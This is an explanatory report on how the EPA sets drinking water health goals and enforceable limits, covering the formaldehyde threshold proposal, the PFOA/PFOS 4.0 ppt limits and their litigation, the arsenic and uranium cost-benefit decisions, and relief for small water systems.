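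In December 2025, under the Trump administration, EPA proposed to drop that estimate. Its *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) takes a threshold approach based on sensory irritation, an effect of breathing formaldehyde for a short time. EPA reasons that exposures low enough to prevent irritation will also prevent cancer, so it does not need to calculate the cancer risk separately. EPA used similar reasoning about liver damage from chloroform. Even with this change, EPA still considers formaldehyde an unreasonable risk to health.

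EPA cites the duty to use the best available science, which also applies under this law, and the advice of its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals. Many committee members had concluded in 2024 that formaldehyde causes cancer mainly by a route other than DNA damage. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA, 2026) disagreed, calling the threshold approach inconsistent with current knowledge and with EPA's own cancer guidelines in its comments. The scientific case for a threshold is therefore more contested for formaldehyde than it was for chloroform, where EPA, its expert panel and its Science Advisory Board all supported one by 2000.

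EPA has also cast doubt on its older risk estimates more generally. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, ordered staff in April 2026 to add disclaimers to the IRIS website. NRDC's *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), a critical brief published in October, predicts that if the formaldehyde change succeeds, EPA will probably treat other carcinogens, including hexavalent chromium, the same way. Goldhaber's *In Assessing Cancer Risk It's Time to Follow the Science* takes the opposite side, arguing that regulators have relied on a flawed model for more than six decades.

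The no-threshold model for radiation is under pressure too. President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its use of the model. NRDC reports that the commission has since proposed to abolish the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, while admitting that it could not refute the science behind the model. In *Waukesha*, EPA defended its approach partly by noting that the commission and the Department of Energy used the same model. If the commission abandons it, EPA will no longer be able to make that argument, but it will still have the data on bomb survivors and the laboratory studies.

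None of these measures changes a health goal for drinking water. But if EPA found a threshold for a carcinogen that now has a zero goal, the chloroform decision would require it to raise the goal when it next revised the rule. Opponents could sue, but if EPA could explain its new finding, courts would give it the same deference that protected the zero goal for uranium.

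## How the feasible limit is found

When the health goal for a contaminant is zero, the enforceable limit depends on what EPA finds to be feasible. EPA compares three levels:

- the health goal;
- the lowest level that the best treatment proven in the field can reach, at a cost that large water systems can afford;
- the practical quantitation level, which is the lowest level that ordinary laboratories can measure reliably.

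The limit is normally the highest of three levels, which are the goal, the lowest level treatment can reach, and the lowest level laboratories can measure reliably. Suppose a chemical has a goal of zero, treatment can bring it down to 1 ppb, and laboratories can measure it reliably down to 5 ppb. The limit is then 5 ppb. If better instruments could measure it reliably down to 0.5 ppb, the limit would fall to 1 ppb, the lowest level treatment can reach. If the goal were 20 ppb, the limit would be 20 ppb, and better treatment or measurement would not change it.

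The feasible limit for a carcinogen often depends on how little of it laboratories can reliably measure. In the preamble to its PFAS rule, EPA (2024) explained that when the goal is zero and treatment is feasible, it typically sets the limit at the practical quantitation level. It did this in 1987 for benzene, vinyl chloride and the other three carcinogens that had received zero goals in 1985. The limits of 5 ppb for benzene and 2 ppb for vinyl chloride therefore reflect what laboratories could measure at the time, not a judgment by EPA that the two amounts were equally safe.

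### From treatment to measurement

EPA starts by looking for treatment that works. It asks whether water systems already use a technology, whether studies describe it in enough detail to model its costs, whether it needs more research, and whether large and medium-sized systems could use it at a reasonable cost. The technology doesn't have to be common. Until 1986 the Act referred to "generally available" technology. EPA argued in its *Respondents' Final Brief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the PFAS rule, that Congress removed those words so that the agency could rely on treatment that few systems yet use.

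EPA then looks for the practical quantitation level. A regulator that can't distinguish 1 ppb from 3 ppb would have trouble enforcing a limit of 1 ppb. The Act's definition of "feasible" covers treatment and cost but doesn't mention measurement, so EPA relies on another provision, which allows a numeric limit only if it is feasible to measure the contaminant in the water. EPA also cites a 1995 Senate committee report that treats the limits of testing technology as part of feasibility.

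### Activated carbon as the minimum

Congress decided part of the feasibility question for synthetic organic chemicals, a class that includes all PFAS. Under the U.S. Code, treatment with granular activated carbon "is feasible" for these chemicals, and EPA may not name any technology as the best available for them unless it is at least as effective as carbon. The carbon's porous grains trap organic chemicals as water flows past, and operators replace or reactivate the carbon once it fills up.

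EPA can therefore treat carbon as feasible without first proving that it is affordable. The agency also can't choose a cheap filter that removes half of a pesticide, call it the best available, and set a loose limit to match. If a more effective treatment than carbon becomes available, EPA can use it to justify a stricter limit.

### What large systems can afford

The Act tells EPA to take cost "into consideration" but doesn't specify whose cost. For that, EPA uses the 1974 House committee report, which based feasibility on "what may reasonably be afforded by large metropolitan or regional public water systems". A House committee said the 1996 amendments to the Act kept the basic process for setting standards. Fifty years after the 1974 report, EPA cited the same passage in its PFAS rule.

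The choice of benchmark matters because treatment is usually much cheaper per household in a city. Suppose a plant costs $1 million a year to run and serves 100,000 households, so each pays $10. A plant serving 200 households might cost only $100,000 a year, but each household would pay $500. Because EPA asks only whether the city can pay, it can judge a limit feasible even if many villages would struggle to meet it. Congress addressed the difficulties of small systems in separate provisions.

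In *City of Portland v. EPA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit summed up "feasible" as "technically possible and affordable". EPA therefore asks whether large water systems can bear the cost, without yet weighing that cost against the health benefits.

### How EPA arrived at 4.0 ppt for PFOA and PFOS

In April 2024, EPA set a health goal of zero and a limit of 4.0 ppt for each of PFOA and PFOS. It had also asked for comments on limits of 5.0 and 10.0 ppt.

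Measurement, rather than treatment, kept the limit from going lower. EPA found that several technologies, including granular activated carbon, could reduce both chemicals to below 4.0 ppt in the field, and that large metropolitan systems could reasonably afford them.

To find the practical quantitation level, EPA used studies from 2017 to 2019 in which several laboratories had tested the measurement methods. It looked for the lowest concentration at which a laboratory's future readings would, with 99% confidence, fall between 50% and 150% of the true amount. It then combined the laboratories' results to find a level that 75% of laboratories could achieve, with 95% confidence. This level was 4 ppt for both chemicals. At that precision, a sample containing 4 ppt could give a reading from 2 to 6 ppt.

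Some commenters wanted a lower limit, or even zero, because some laboratories can measure smaller amounts. Of the 53 laboratories that had applied to take part in EPA's latest national testing programme, 47 had confirmed that they could report results at 2 ppt or less. EPA considered such results useful as a warning to plant operators but too imprecise to justify ordering a town to build a treatment plant. It also worried that fewer laboratories could do the testing at a lower level. The 4.0 ppt figure therefore depends partly on how much error EPA will tolerate and how many laboratories it wants to include.

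The feasible limit also depends on when EPA calculates it. In the national testing programme of 2012 to 2016, the lowest levels that laboratories had to report were 20 ppt for PFOA and 40 ppt for PFOS. If EPA had set limits at those levels at the time, the PFOA limit would have been five times as high as today's and the PFOS limit ten times as high.

Water suppliers raised the opposite objection. They try to keep contaminants comfortably below the limit, and they said they couldn't do this reliably if laboratories couldn't measure levels below it. EPA replied that the rules for judging compliance already give suppliers some margin. EPA averages a system's results over a year and counts any result below 4.0 ppt as zero. Suppose four quarterly samples contain 9, 3, 3 and 3 ppt. The true average is 4.5 ppt, but EPA averages 9, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 2.25 ppt, so the system complies.

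### What the last few parts per trillion cost

Two associations of water suppliers, the American Water Works Association and the Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies, are challenging the rule in the D.C. Circuit. Their brief (American Water Works Association, 2026) uses EPA's estimates to compare limits of 10.0 and 4.0 ppt for the two chemicals. The table shows their figures, with the benefits at 4.0 ppt calculated from the cost and the net benefit.

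| Per year | Limits of 10.0 ppt | Limits of 4.0 ppt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $500 million | $1,540 million | +$1,040 million |
| Health benefits in dollars | $665 million | About $1,546 million | About +$881 million |
| Net benefit | $165 million | About $6 million | About −$159 million |

At 4.0 ppt the benefits still slightly exceed the costs, but tightening the limit from 10.0 to 4.0 ppt adds more costs than benefits. The associations explain that many systems have between 4 and 10 ppt in their water and would need to build treatment plants only under the stricter limit.

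These estimates leave out benefits that EPA could not express in dollars, such as some of the expected reductions in harm to the immune system, the liver and child development. EPA concluded that, for the rule as a whole, these benefits were substantial and might exceed those it had counted. By these estimates, the uncounted benefits of going from 10.0 to 4.0 ppt would have to be worth about $159 million a year for the stricter limit's added benefits to match its added costs.

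The associations also think EPA's cost estimate is far too low. They hired the engineering firm Black & Veatch, which put the cost of the PFOA and PFOS limits at $2.45 billion a year, about three times EPA's initial estimate of $772 million. EPA later updated its prices and other assumptions, and the estimate in the final rule was twice the initial one. In its March 2026 brief, EPA replied that the firm's model had overestimated the cost in 88% of the case studies the utilities had submitted, while EPA's own model usually came within 10% of a vendor's prices. But EPA also said the case studies lacked the detail to be compared meaningfully with its own model, so they may not be a good test of the firm's model either.

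### Is an expensive limit still feasible?

The water associations headed this part of their brief with a claim that the limits "are not feasible", but they argued mainly about costs and benefits. They quoted the Act's requirement that a limit "shall not be more stringent than is feasible", which comes from the exception for treatment that creates other health risks. EPA did not use that exception to set the PFOA and PFOS limits.

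EPA answered that feasibility doesn't depend on whether benefits exceed costs, and that the D.C. Circuit had already decided this in *City of Portland*. EPA also had a strong argument from the cost-benefit override, its power since 1996 to loosen a feasible limit whose benefits don't justify its costs. EPA would never need the override if, as the associations argued, a limit were feasible only when its benefits justified its costs. EPA added that the court may not review the agency's comparison of costs and benefits unless the agency has used the override.

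The manufacturers who joined the lawsuit, including the chemical company Chemours, did challenge feasibility, arguing that there might not be enough equipment, trained staff or laboratories for every water system to comply. EPA pointed to suppliers with spare capacity, to 25 accredited laboratories beyond the 53 in its testing programme, and to the two extra years it had already given every system. According to EPA's brief, the manufacturers did not dispute the practical quantitation level, the choice of technologies or the finding that water systems could afford them.

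The manufacturers also wanted EPA to consider limits of 20 ppt for PFOA and 40 ppt for PFOS, the reporting levels from 2012. EPA refused because laboratories had since improved. A limit based on outdated instruments no longer meets the requirement to be as close to the goal as is feasible.

The D.C. Circuit heard the case on September 18, 2026, according to the Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. EPA has also proposed extending water systems' deadline for meeting the two limits from 2029 to 2031, while keeping the limits at 4.0 ppt. It had not finalized the change by November 21, Jones (2026) reported in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*.

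### When treatment creates another risk

The feasible limit is not always the healthiest one. For example, water suppliers could reduce chloroform by adding less chlorine, but more microbes might then survive. Paragraph 5 of the same part of the Act lets EPA set a different limit when the treatment that the feasible limit is based on would make the water more dangerous, either by raising the level of another contaminant or by interfering with treatment that suppliers need to comply with another rule.

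EPA must then choose limits or treatment methods that minimise the overall risk to health. Suppose that lowering the limit for a chemical from 10 to 5 ppb would prevent four illnesses a year but cause nine infections. EPA could keep the limit at 10 ppb, or choose a level in between if that led to fewer illnesses in total. It may not use the exception to require more than is feasible.

Unlike the cost-benefit override, this exception compares one health risk with another. EPA can use it even if the stricter treatment is free, but not merely because the treatment is expensive.

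### The argument over feasibility standards

Congress has written similar tests into other laws on pollution and workplace safety, and legal scholars disagree about whether the tests make sense. In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) examined one rule from EPA and one from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They concluded that feasibility analysis produces both too much regulation and too little, and that government should not use it.

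In a blog post also titled *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Posner describes the method as regulating a hazard as far as possible without causing widespread economic disruption, such as bankruptcies or plant closures. A rich industry may therefore have to spend heavily for a very small gain in safety, while a struggling one can avoid a rule that would save many lives. Masur and Posner prefer the economic test that Waisman (2016) quotes from their article, under which a firm should take a precaution when its marginal benefits exceed its marginal costs.

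David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, defended feasibility standards in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011). He imagines a rule that costs television makers $10 million and prevents one painful death from cancer. If the industry sold a million sets a year, it could raise the price of each by $10, and hardly anyone would notice. But if the same cost shut down much of the industry, 10,000 people would lose their jobs.

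A standard cost-benefit test would reject the rule in both cases, because agencies at the time valued a life at less than $10 million. Driesen thinks the two cases are very different, because costs spread over many people barely affect anyone's welfare, whereas cancer and unemployment can ruin lives. He therefore argues that an agency should regulate serious hazards as strictly as it can without causing widespread plant closures. He presents this as one reasonable principle among several, and accepts that someone who puts human life first might want even stricter regulation.

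The PFAS rule gives Masur and Posner a good example of possible overregulation. EPA had to choose the lowest feasible limit even though, by its own estimate, going from 10.0 to 4.0 ppt cost $159 million a year more than the benefits EPA could count. The override Congress added softens this requirement, but EPA can use it only when the benefits of the feasible limit as a whole don't justify its costs, so it can't choose 10.0 ppt merely because the net benefit would be larger.

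Their charge of underregulation also has some force, though for a different reason. Driesen reports that they fault feasibility standards for relying on existing technology instead of pushing industry to invent something better. Treatment could reduce PFOA and PFOS below 4.0 ppt, but EPA set the limit there because laboratories could not reliably measure lower levels. It would have had to do so however many cancers a lower limit might prevent.

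Masur and Posner also warn that an agency can manipulate the result by deciding which firms count as the industry. EPA is less able to do this with drinking water because it has followed the same 1974 benchmark for decades. But that benchmark excludes the systems where treatment costs the most per household.

Driesen's argument fits large cities better than small towns. The PFOA and PFOS limits cost $1.54 billion a year, or about $5 for each of the 322 million people whom community systems serve, which is less than the extra cost of the television in his example. But EPA predicted that only 6% to 10% of systems would exceed one of the PFAS rule's limits, and the customers of those systems would pay for most of the treatment unless they received outside help. The water associations estimate that treatment could cost some households hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year. Driesen concedes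 that a price rise for an essential good can seriously harm poor people, and answers that governments should repair the safety net, for example through food stamps, health insurance and help with heating bills.

Driesen's stopping point also has no obvious equivalent in drinking water. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, describes feasible risk reduction as reducing a risk as far as possible without ending the activity that causes it. Unlike a television factory, which can close, a city has to keep supplying water. If EPA tightened limits until suppliers shut down, it might never reach a stopping point, so it needs a test of what they can afford.

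Driesen is more persuasive when he argues that cost-benefit analysis depends on arbitrary assumptions and leaves out harms that nobody can measure. EPA calculated that the PFAS rule as a whole would produce a net benefit of $760,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of its cost. A slightly higher cost estimate for carbon filters, or a slightly lower value for a prevented illness, would have turned the gain into a loss. The practical quantitation level also rests on a judgement about acceptable error, but none of the parties suing EPA disputed the figure of 4.0 ppt.

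## Arsenic and limits set by costs and benefits

In 2001 EPA concluded that water systems could feasibly reduce arsenic to 3 ppb, but it set the enforceable limit at 10 ppb. The cost-benefit override, which Congress added to the Act in 1996, let it set a weaker limit because the benefits of the feasible one would not justify its costs. EPA had first used the override six weeks earlier, for uranium. Both contaminants have a health goal of zero.

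### How the override works

Under the U.S. Code, the analysis that EPA publishes with each proposed limit must cover:

- the health benefits, including those EPA cannot quantify and those that come from removing other contaminants at the same time;
- the costs of complying with the limit, but not the costs of complying with other regulations;
- the extra costs and benefits of each alternative limit under consideration;
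- the effects on vulnerable groups, such as infants, pregnant women and elderly people;
- any new health risk that compliance would create;
- the uncertainties in all of these estimates.

EPA must then say whether the benefits of the feasible limit justify its costs. If they do not, EPA may instead choose a limit that "maximizes health risk reduction benefits at a cost that is justified by the benefits".

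Under the Act, the preferred limit is the one that protects health the most among those whose benefits cover their costs, even if another limit has a larger net benefit. Suppose the feasible limit costs $100 million a year and has benefits worth $60 million. A looser limit costs $40 million and has benefits of $45 million, and a very loose one costs $10 million and has benefits of $30 million. The very loose limit has the largest net benefit, at $20 million, but the $40 million limit is preferred because it protects health more and its benefits still cover its costs.

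In the final arsenic rule, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001), EPA likewise reasoned that the benefits it could express in dollars need not equal the costs to justify them, because Congress had also told it to consider benefits it could not quantify.

Congress barred EPA from using the override to set limits for disinfectants and their byproducts in the two rules that Congress scheduled in 1996, or to weaken controls on the parasite *Cryptosporidium*.

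EPA also can't use this power if the feasible limit is worth its cost for large systems and any smaller ones unlikely to get a variance, combined. Suppose a limit would bring these systems $50 million in benefits for $40 million, while the remaining small systems would get $5 million in benefits for $60 million. Nationally, costs would exceed benefits by $45 million, but EPA would still have to keep the feasible limit and leave the remaining small systems to seek variances. This restriction doesn't apply if the contaminant occurs almost exclusively in small systems eligible for variances.

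The override is also of little use for loosening existing limits. In *Waukesha*, the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's view that the anti-backsliding clause prevents it from raising an existing limit on the basis of costs and benefits alone. EPA can still use the override when it first regulates a contaminant, as with uranium, or when it tightens an old limit by less than is feasible, as with arsenic.

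### The uranium limit

EPA set the goal for uranium at zero because of the cancer risk, but uranium can also damage the kidneys. The agency found that a limit of 20 ppb was feasible and would protect the kidneys. It expected 30 ppb to protect them too, with essentially the same health benefits at a much lower cost, but thought higher levels might cause serious harm. It therefore set the limit at 30 ppb in December 2000.

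The challengers in *Waukesha* wanted a limit of 40 ppb. By their figures, loosening the limit from 20 to 30 ppb saved $45.2 million, and going on to 40 ppb would save another $64.1 million. They argued that if the first saving justified loosening the limit, the larger second one did too. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that they had ignored the extra cancers at 40 ppb. EPA's analysis showed that tightening the limit from 40 to 30 ppb cost less per cancer avoided than tightening it from 30 to 20 ppb, and kidney risks increased substantially above 30 ppb.

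The challengers also objected that EPA had published its initial analysis only for 20, 40 and 80 ppb, and had estimated the costs and benefits of 30 ppb largely by interpolation. The court allowed this because 30 ppb lay between the published options and the challengers could not say what they would have added if EPA had openly proposed 30 ppb.

A third objection was that EPA had left out the cost of cleaning up hazardous waste sites, where regulators often use drinking water limits as clean-up standards. The court agreed with EPA that the Act allowed this. In the chloroform case, the same court had treated higher clean-up costs as a practical effect of the zero goal. So a drinking water standard can impose costs on industry that EPA does not have to count when it decides whether the standard is worthwhile.

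### From 50 ppb to 10 ppb

Arsenic occurs naturally in some groundwater and, at high doses, causes cancers of the skin, bladder and lungs. The drinking water limit of 50 ppb dated from the 1970s, and in 1996 Congress ordered EPA to replace it. EPA had to propose a new limit by January 1, 2000 and issue the final rule a year later. Congress also authorised $2.5 million a year for four years of research into the risks of low doses.

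EPA published its proposal on June 22, 2000, almost six months late. It proposed a goal of zero and a limit of 5 ppb, and asked for comments on 3, 10 and 20 ppb. According to an EPA fact sheet, Congress later extended the deadline for the final rule to June 22, 2001. EPA published the final rule, which set a limit of 10 ppb, in the Federal Register on January 22, 2001, three weeks after the original deadline and five months before the new one.

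EPA set the zero goal for arsenic ten months after it lost the chloroform case. Like chloroform, arsenic doesn't react directly with DNA, so there was some reason to suspect a threshold. But while EPA had concluded that chloroform acts by killing cells, it still listed the way arsenic causes cancer among the main uncertainties in its assessment. It therefore kept the no-threshold assumption for arsenic.

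Almost all the commenters agreed that the benefits of 3 ppb would not justify the costs. Some doubted that 3 ppb was feasible, arguing that EPA had overestimated what laboratories could measure and what treatment could achieve. EPA maintained that it was feasible but noted that the dispute hardly mattered for a limit of 10 ppb.

### Why EPA chose 10 ppb

EPA estimated the yearly costs and benefits of four possible limits. The table gives its figures in 1999 dollars, using the 3% discount rate that EPA preferred for spreading the cost of new equipment over time.

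| Limit | Cost | Benefits valued in dollars | Net benefit | Cancers avoided | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ppb | $698 million | $214–491 million | −$484 to −$207 million | 57–138 | 33–74 |
| 5 ppb | $415 million | $191–356 million | −$224 to −$59 million | 51–100 | 29–54 |
| 10 ppb | $180 million | $140–198 million | −$41 to +$17 million | 37–56 | 21–30 |
| 20 ppb | $67 million | $66–75 million | −$1 to +$9 million | 19–20 | 10–11 |

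The cost rises steeply because stricter limits affect many more people. EPA estimated that a limit of 10 ppb would raise costs for about 3 million households, and a limit of 3 ppb for about 11 million. Most of the water systems added by a stricter limit would have only a little arsenic to remove, so their customers would gain relatively little.

The differences between the limits show this more clearly. The last column below divides the extra cost of moving from one limit to the next by the number of extra cancers the move would avoid.

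| Tightening the limit | Extra cost | Extra benefits | Cost per extra cancer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 20 ppb | $67 million | $66–75 million | $3.4–3.5 million |
| From 20 to 10 ppb | $114 million | $73–122 million | $3.2–6.2 million |
| From 10 to 5 ppb | $234 million | $52–158 million | $5.3–17.1 million |
| From 5 to 3 ppb | $283 million | $23–135 million | $7.4–46.4 million |

Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 ppb would cost more than it gains, even at the top of EPA's range of benefits. These figures are a good reason to reject 3 and 5 ppb, but they are much less useful for choosing between 10 and 20 ppb. At the midpoints of the ranges, a 20 ppb limit has a net benefit of about $4 million a year and a 10 ppb limit a net cost of about $12 million. EPA declined to name a best estimate within its ranges because it considered the health studies too uncertain.

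EPA chose 10 ppb over 20 ppb mainly because of the wording of the override. It thought that the two limits had similar ratios of benefits to costs but that 10 ppb was clearly more protective, so 20 ppb would not "maximize" the reduction in risk. EPA also relied on benefits it could not value, such as possible reductions in skin, kidney, liver and prostate cancer and in damage to the heart, lungs and nervous system.

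The uncounted benefits that EPA used to defend 10 ppb could also justify 5 ppb. On EPA's high estimate, they would need to be worth about $77 million a year for the step from 10 to 5 ppb to break even. EPA defended its rejection of 5 ppb by saying that it had probably overestimated the bladder and lung cancers. If so, it had also overestimated the counted benefits of 10 ppb. EPA did not show that the uncounted benefits and the possible overestimate balanced at 10 ppb.

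Commenters had also wanted EPA to be no stricter than the World Health Organization, whose standard was 10 ppb. EPA's final limit was the same, but the agency said that the WHO had based its standard on health effects, mainly skin cancer, while EPA had also considered costs and treatment.

### The suspension in 2001

The incoming Bush administration had told agencies to hold back rules that were not yet in the Federal Register. According to Burnett and Hahn's *Costly Benefit*, a Cato Institute article, the arsenic rule appeared there two days later anyway. On March 23, 2001, the day the rule was due to take effect, EPA delayed it by 60 days, and in May the agency delayed it again, until February 2002. Water systems still had until January 2006 to comply.

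The delay caused a public outcry. Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the dispute in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2001). He cites an April 2001 poll in which 56% of Americans opposed the administration's decision and 34% approved of it. The House of Representatives voted in July to reinstate the rule. Sunstein thought that people reacted strongly because they knew arsenic as a poison, and that many assumed any amount of a cancer-causing substance was unacceptable.

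During the delay, three expert panels reviewed the science, costs and benefits, and the administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the effects of low doses. In a 1999 report on arsenic, the Academy had advised that EPA knew enough to lower the 50 ppb limit, but had also called for more studies of people exposed to low doses, so both sides could find support in it.

On October 31, 2001, the head of EPA announced that the agency would not postpone the rule further. The rule took effect in February 2002 with the limit still at 10 ppb, and EPA (2003) confirmed the compliance date of January 23, 2006.

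### What moved the benefit estimates

The benefits of an arsenic limit depend on how many cancers arsenic causes at low doses, how soon the risk falls when people drink cleaner water, and how much money a prevented death is worth.

#### The dose-response curve

EPA based its estimates on a study of villagers in Taiwan who had drunk water with far more arsenic than Americans usually do. The study assigned everyone in a village the median arsenic level of its tested wells, though levels varied by well and season. The villagers were also poor, had less nutritious diets than Americans and took in more arsenic from food and cooking water. EPA then had to estimate what much lower doses would do to Americans.

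Many commenters preferred a 1999 study by Lewis and colleagues of people in Utah. It found fewer cancers than the Taiwanese results would predict, which suggested that EPA's estimates were too high for the United States.

EPA kept the Taiwanese data but made two adjustments, which produced much of the range in its estimates. For the low estimate, it allowed for the arsenic villagers consumed in food and cooking water, which may have caused some of the cancers otherwise attributed to drinking water. For the high estimate, it allowed for villagers who had survived bladder cancer, because the study counted only deaths. If 80% of patients died, every 100 deaths represented 125 cases.

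Neither adjustment establishes the shape of the dose-response curve at low doses. Sunstein quotes a toxicology textbook in which several models fit the same data for a chemical but differ by a factor of 70,000 in the risk they predict at low doses. The chemical wasn't arsenic, and EPA's range was far narrower, but the example shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the choice of model. Burnett and Hahn objected to EPA's use of a straight line for this reason.

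#### The delay before cancer

Cancer often takes years to develop, so cleaner water may not prevent many deaths at first. Economists usually discount later benefits. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit worth $100 in 20 years is worth about $55 today, and at 7% it is worth about $26.

EPA's Science Advisory Board recommended including this delay in the main analysis. EPA refused because nobody knew how long the delay was for arsenic, and instead tested delays of 5, 10 and 20 years separately. In the main analysis, EPA in effect assumed no delay, though it admitted that the benefits were unlikely to be immediate.

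The choice could reverse the result. In the main analysis, the fatal cancers avoided at 10 ppb were worth $130–182 million a year. With a 20-year delay, a 3% discount rate and a small allowance for rising incomes, they were worth $73–103 million. Avoiding non-fatal cancers adds another $10–16 million, for a total of $83–119 million, well below the cost of $180 million.

A 10-year delay makes the counted benefits smaller than the costs. Even with EPA's larger allowance for rising incomes, and an extra 7% because people don't choose the risk, the benefits total at most $177 million. With a five-year delay and the same adjustments, they total at most about $202 million, so they could still cover the costs.

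EPA had some evidence for a short delay. It suspected that arsenic acts late in cancer's development, by speeding up tumours that have already begun. If so, the risk could fall fairly soon after people stop drinking arsenic, even if most tumours take decades to grow. EPA also noted that the drug cyclophosphamide, at high doses, had caused bladder cancer in patients after as little as seven months.

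One can also argue against discounting these benefits at all. Cleaner water reduces a person's risk as soon as exposure falls, so if the benefit is the reduction in risk, it comes long before a doctor would have found a tumour.

#### The value of a life

EPA valued each prevented death at $6.1 million. Estimates of this kind come from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $610 a year for an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they receive $6.1 million in total for one expected death.

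EPA had no comparable figure for non-fatal cancers, so it used $607,000, an estimate of what people would pay to avoid chronic bronchitis. It acknowledged that people might pay more to avoid cancer.

People might also pay more to avoid dying of cancer than to avoid dying in an accident at work. EPA cited a 1999 study suggesting that this could double the value of a prevented death. At $12.2 million per death, and with no delay, lowering the limit from 10 to 5 ppb would add about $99–304 million a year in benefits and $234 million in costs. A limit of 5 ppb could then pass the test it failed in EPA's main analysis.

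So EPA could have used the same health data to defend 5 ppb, by putting a higher value on preventing cancer deaths, or to argue that even 10 ppb was too strict, by assuming a ten-year delay. The discount rate matters even without a delay. At 7%, the rate the White House budget office preferred, the yearly cost of each limit rises by about 14%, and all four limits cost more than their counted benefits.

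### The dispute over the arithmetic

The Cato Institute article criticised EPA for adopting a rule whose costs exceeded its benefits according to the agency's own estimates. It put the benefits at about $170 million a year, near the middle of EPA's range, and the costs at about $200 million, near EPA's estimate at a 7% discount rate. The calculation is a fair summary of the benefits EPA could value in dollars, but it doesn't show that EPA broke the law, because the Act also requires EPA to consider benefits it can't quantify.

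Sunstein thought nobody could calculate the right answer. Using a range of assumptions he considered reasonable, he found that the rule could save from 0 to 112 lives a year, with benefits of $0 to $560 million. The body of his August 2001 draft gives ranges of 5 to 112 lives and $10 million to $1.2 billion, so the width of the ranges also depended on which assumptions he allowed.

These ranges show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. EPA estimated that a limit of 10 ppb would prevent 21 to 30 deaths a year. Reaching 0 or 112 requires a series of assumptions that all push the estimate in the same direction. Sunstein didn't assign probabilities to the numbers in between, so his work is better evidence against confidence in any single figure than for giving all the figures equal weight.

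Sunstein still favoured cost-benefit analysis. He argued that it forces an agency to disclose its assumptions and shows the public where reasonable people might disagree. He credited Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor and prominent critic of the method, with warning earlier that it can create an illusion of certainty. Heinzerling objected to using cost-benefit estimates to judge regulation, whereas Sunstein wanted agencies to keep producing them, with wider ranges.

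The Center for Progressive Reform's later *Fiddling While Rome Burns* was harsher, describing Sunstein's article as a how-to manual for manipulating both sides of the cost-benefit calculation. It argues that such analyses use up agencies' limited resources and add years to rulemaking while people go on being harmed. Sunstein himself had described part of the article as a primer for lawyers who wanted to challenge regulations. He expected that an industry lawyer could plausibly argue that almost any new arsenic limit was too strict, and an environmental lawyer that it was too lenient.

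For that reason, he wanted judges to defer to EPA as long as it was open and reasonable about its choices. He thought courts should have upheld the Clinton administration's limit, and also a much looser one if the Bush administration had chosen it. The Act already favors such deference, since a court can overturn EPA's comparison of costs and benefits only if it is arbitrary and capricious. Whoever runs EPA would then largely decide where to set the limit between 5 and 20 ppb.

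Sunstein's main proposal was to amend the Act to let EPA apply a strict limit only where it would do the most good. A single national limit holds every system to the same arsenic level, though the need for treatment and its cost vary widely. EPA expected 3,433 of the roughly 74,000 systems covered by the arsenic rule to need treatment, and the average annual cost per household ranged from less than $1 in the largest of these systems to $327 in the smallest. Sunstein also wanted EPA to report who would gain and who would pay, because his preliminary analysis suggested that the heaviest costs would fall on people with below-average incomes.

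## Small water systems, affordability and variances

EPA judges feasibility by what large water systems can afford, but treatment usually costs far more per household in a small one. Suppose a city and a village must remove the same chemical. Treatment costs each of the city's 50,000 households $30 a year. The village's smaller plant costs $60,000 a year, or $400 for each of its 150 households.

Small suppliers may struggle to hire and keep skilled operators, as well as facing money problems, according to *Small Water Systems*, a Congressional Research Service report (Humphreys, 2022). More than half of the community systems that serve up to 3,300 people are private, and most of these are either a sideline of another business, such as a mobile home park, or part of a homeowners' association.

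Systems serving 10,000 people or fewer make up 91% of community water systems but supply only about 17% of the people served by community systems. In 1996 Congress created separate relief for small systems.

### The relief Congress created

The U.S. Code divides small systems into three classes: those serving up to 500 people, 501 to 3,300, and 3,301 to 10,000. When EPA sets a new limit, it must consult the states and list, for each class, any affordable technologies that meet the limit. The list can include prefabricated plants and small units that treat water as it enters a house or at a single tap. Putting filters in 150 kitchens might cost the village less than building a plant, but the supplier would have to control and maintain the filters. The supplier could not use single-tap units to comply with a rule on microbes.

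If no technology that a class of systems can afford meets the limit, EPA must look for a "variance technology", the one that removes the most contaminant at a price the class can afford. Suppose the village's water contains 40 ppb of the chemical and the limit is 5 ppb. If meeting the limit would cost $400 per household, which is too much for systems of this size, but a simpler filter would reduce the level to 15 ppb for $150, EPA could name the simpler filter as the variance technology, provided it first found that the filter protects public health.

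The state could then grant the village a small-system variance under § 300g–4 of the U.S. Code. The state would have to find that the village could not afford to comply by treating its water, changing its source or merging with another system, and that the terms of the variance would adequately protect health. The public gets a hearing, and customers have 30 days to ask EPA to object. Congress ruled out these variances for microbes and for contaminants that EPA regulated before 1986.

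An older kind of variance covers systems of any size whose source water is so poor that they can't meet the limit even with the best available technology.

An exemption gives a system more time to meet the limit. Under *§ 300g–5* of the U.S. Code, a state can grant one for compelling reasons, including cost, if the delay would not pose an unreasonable risk to health. The system must be taking "all practicable steps" to comply. It can't receive an exemption if it has a small-system variance.

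| Relief | Who can get it | Who grants it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-system variance | Systems serving up to 3,300 people, or up to 10,000 with EPA's approval | The state | As long as the system qualifies, with a review at least every five years; the system has three to five years to meet the conditions |
| Source-water variance | Systems of any size with poor source water | The state | Until the deadline in a schedule that the state sets |
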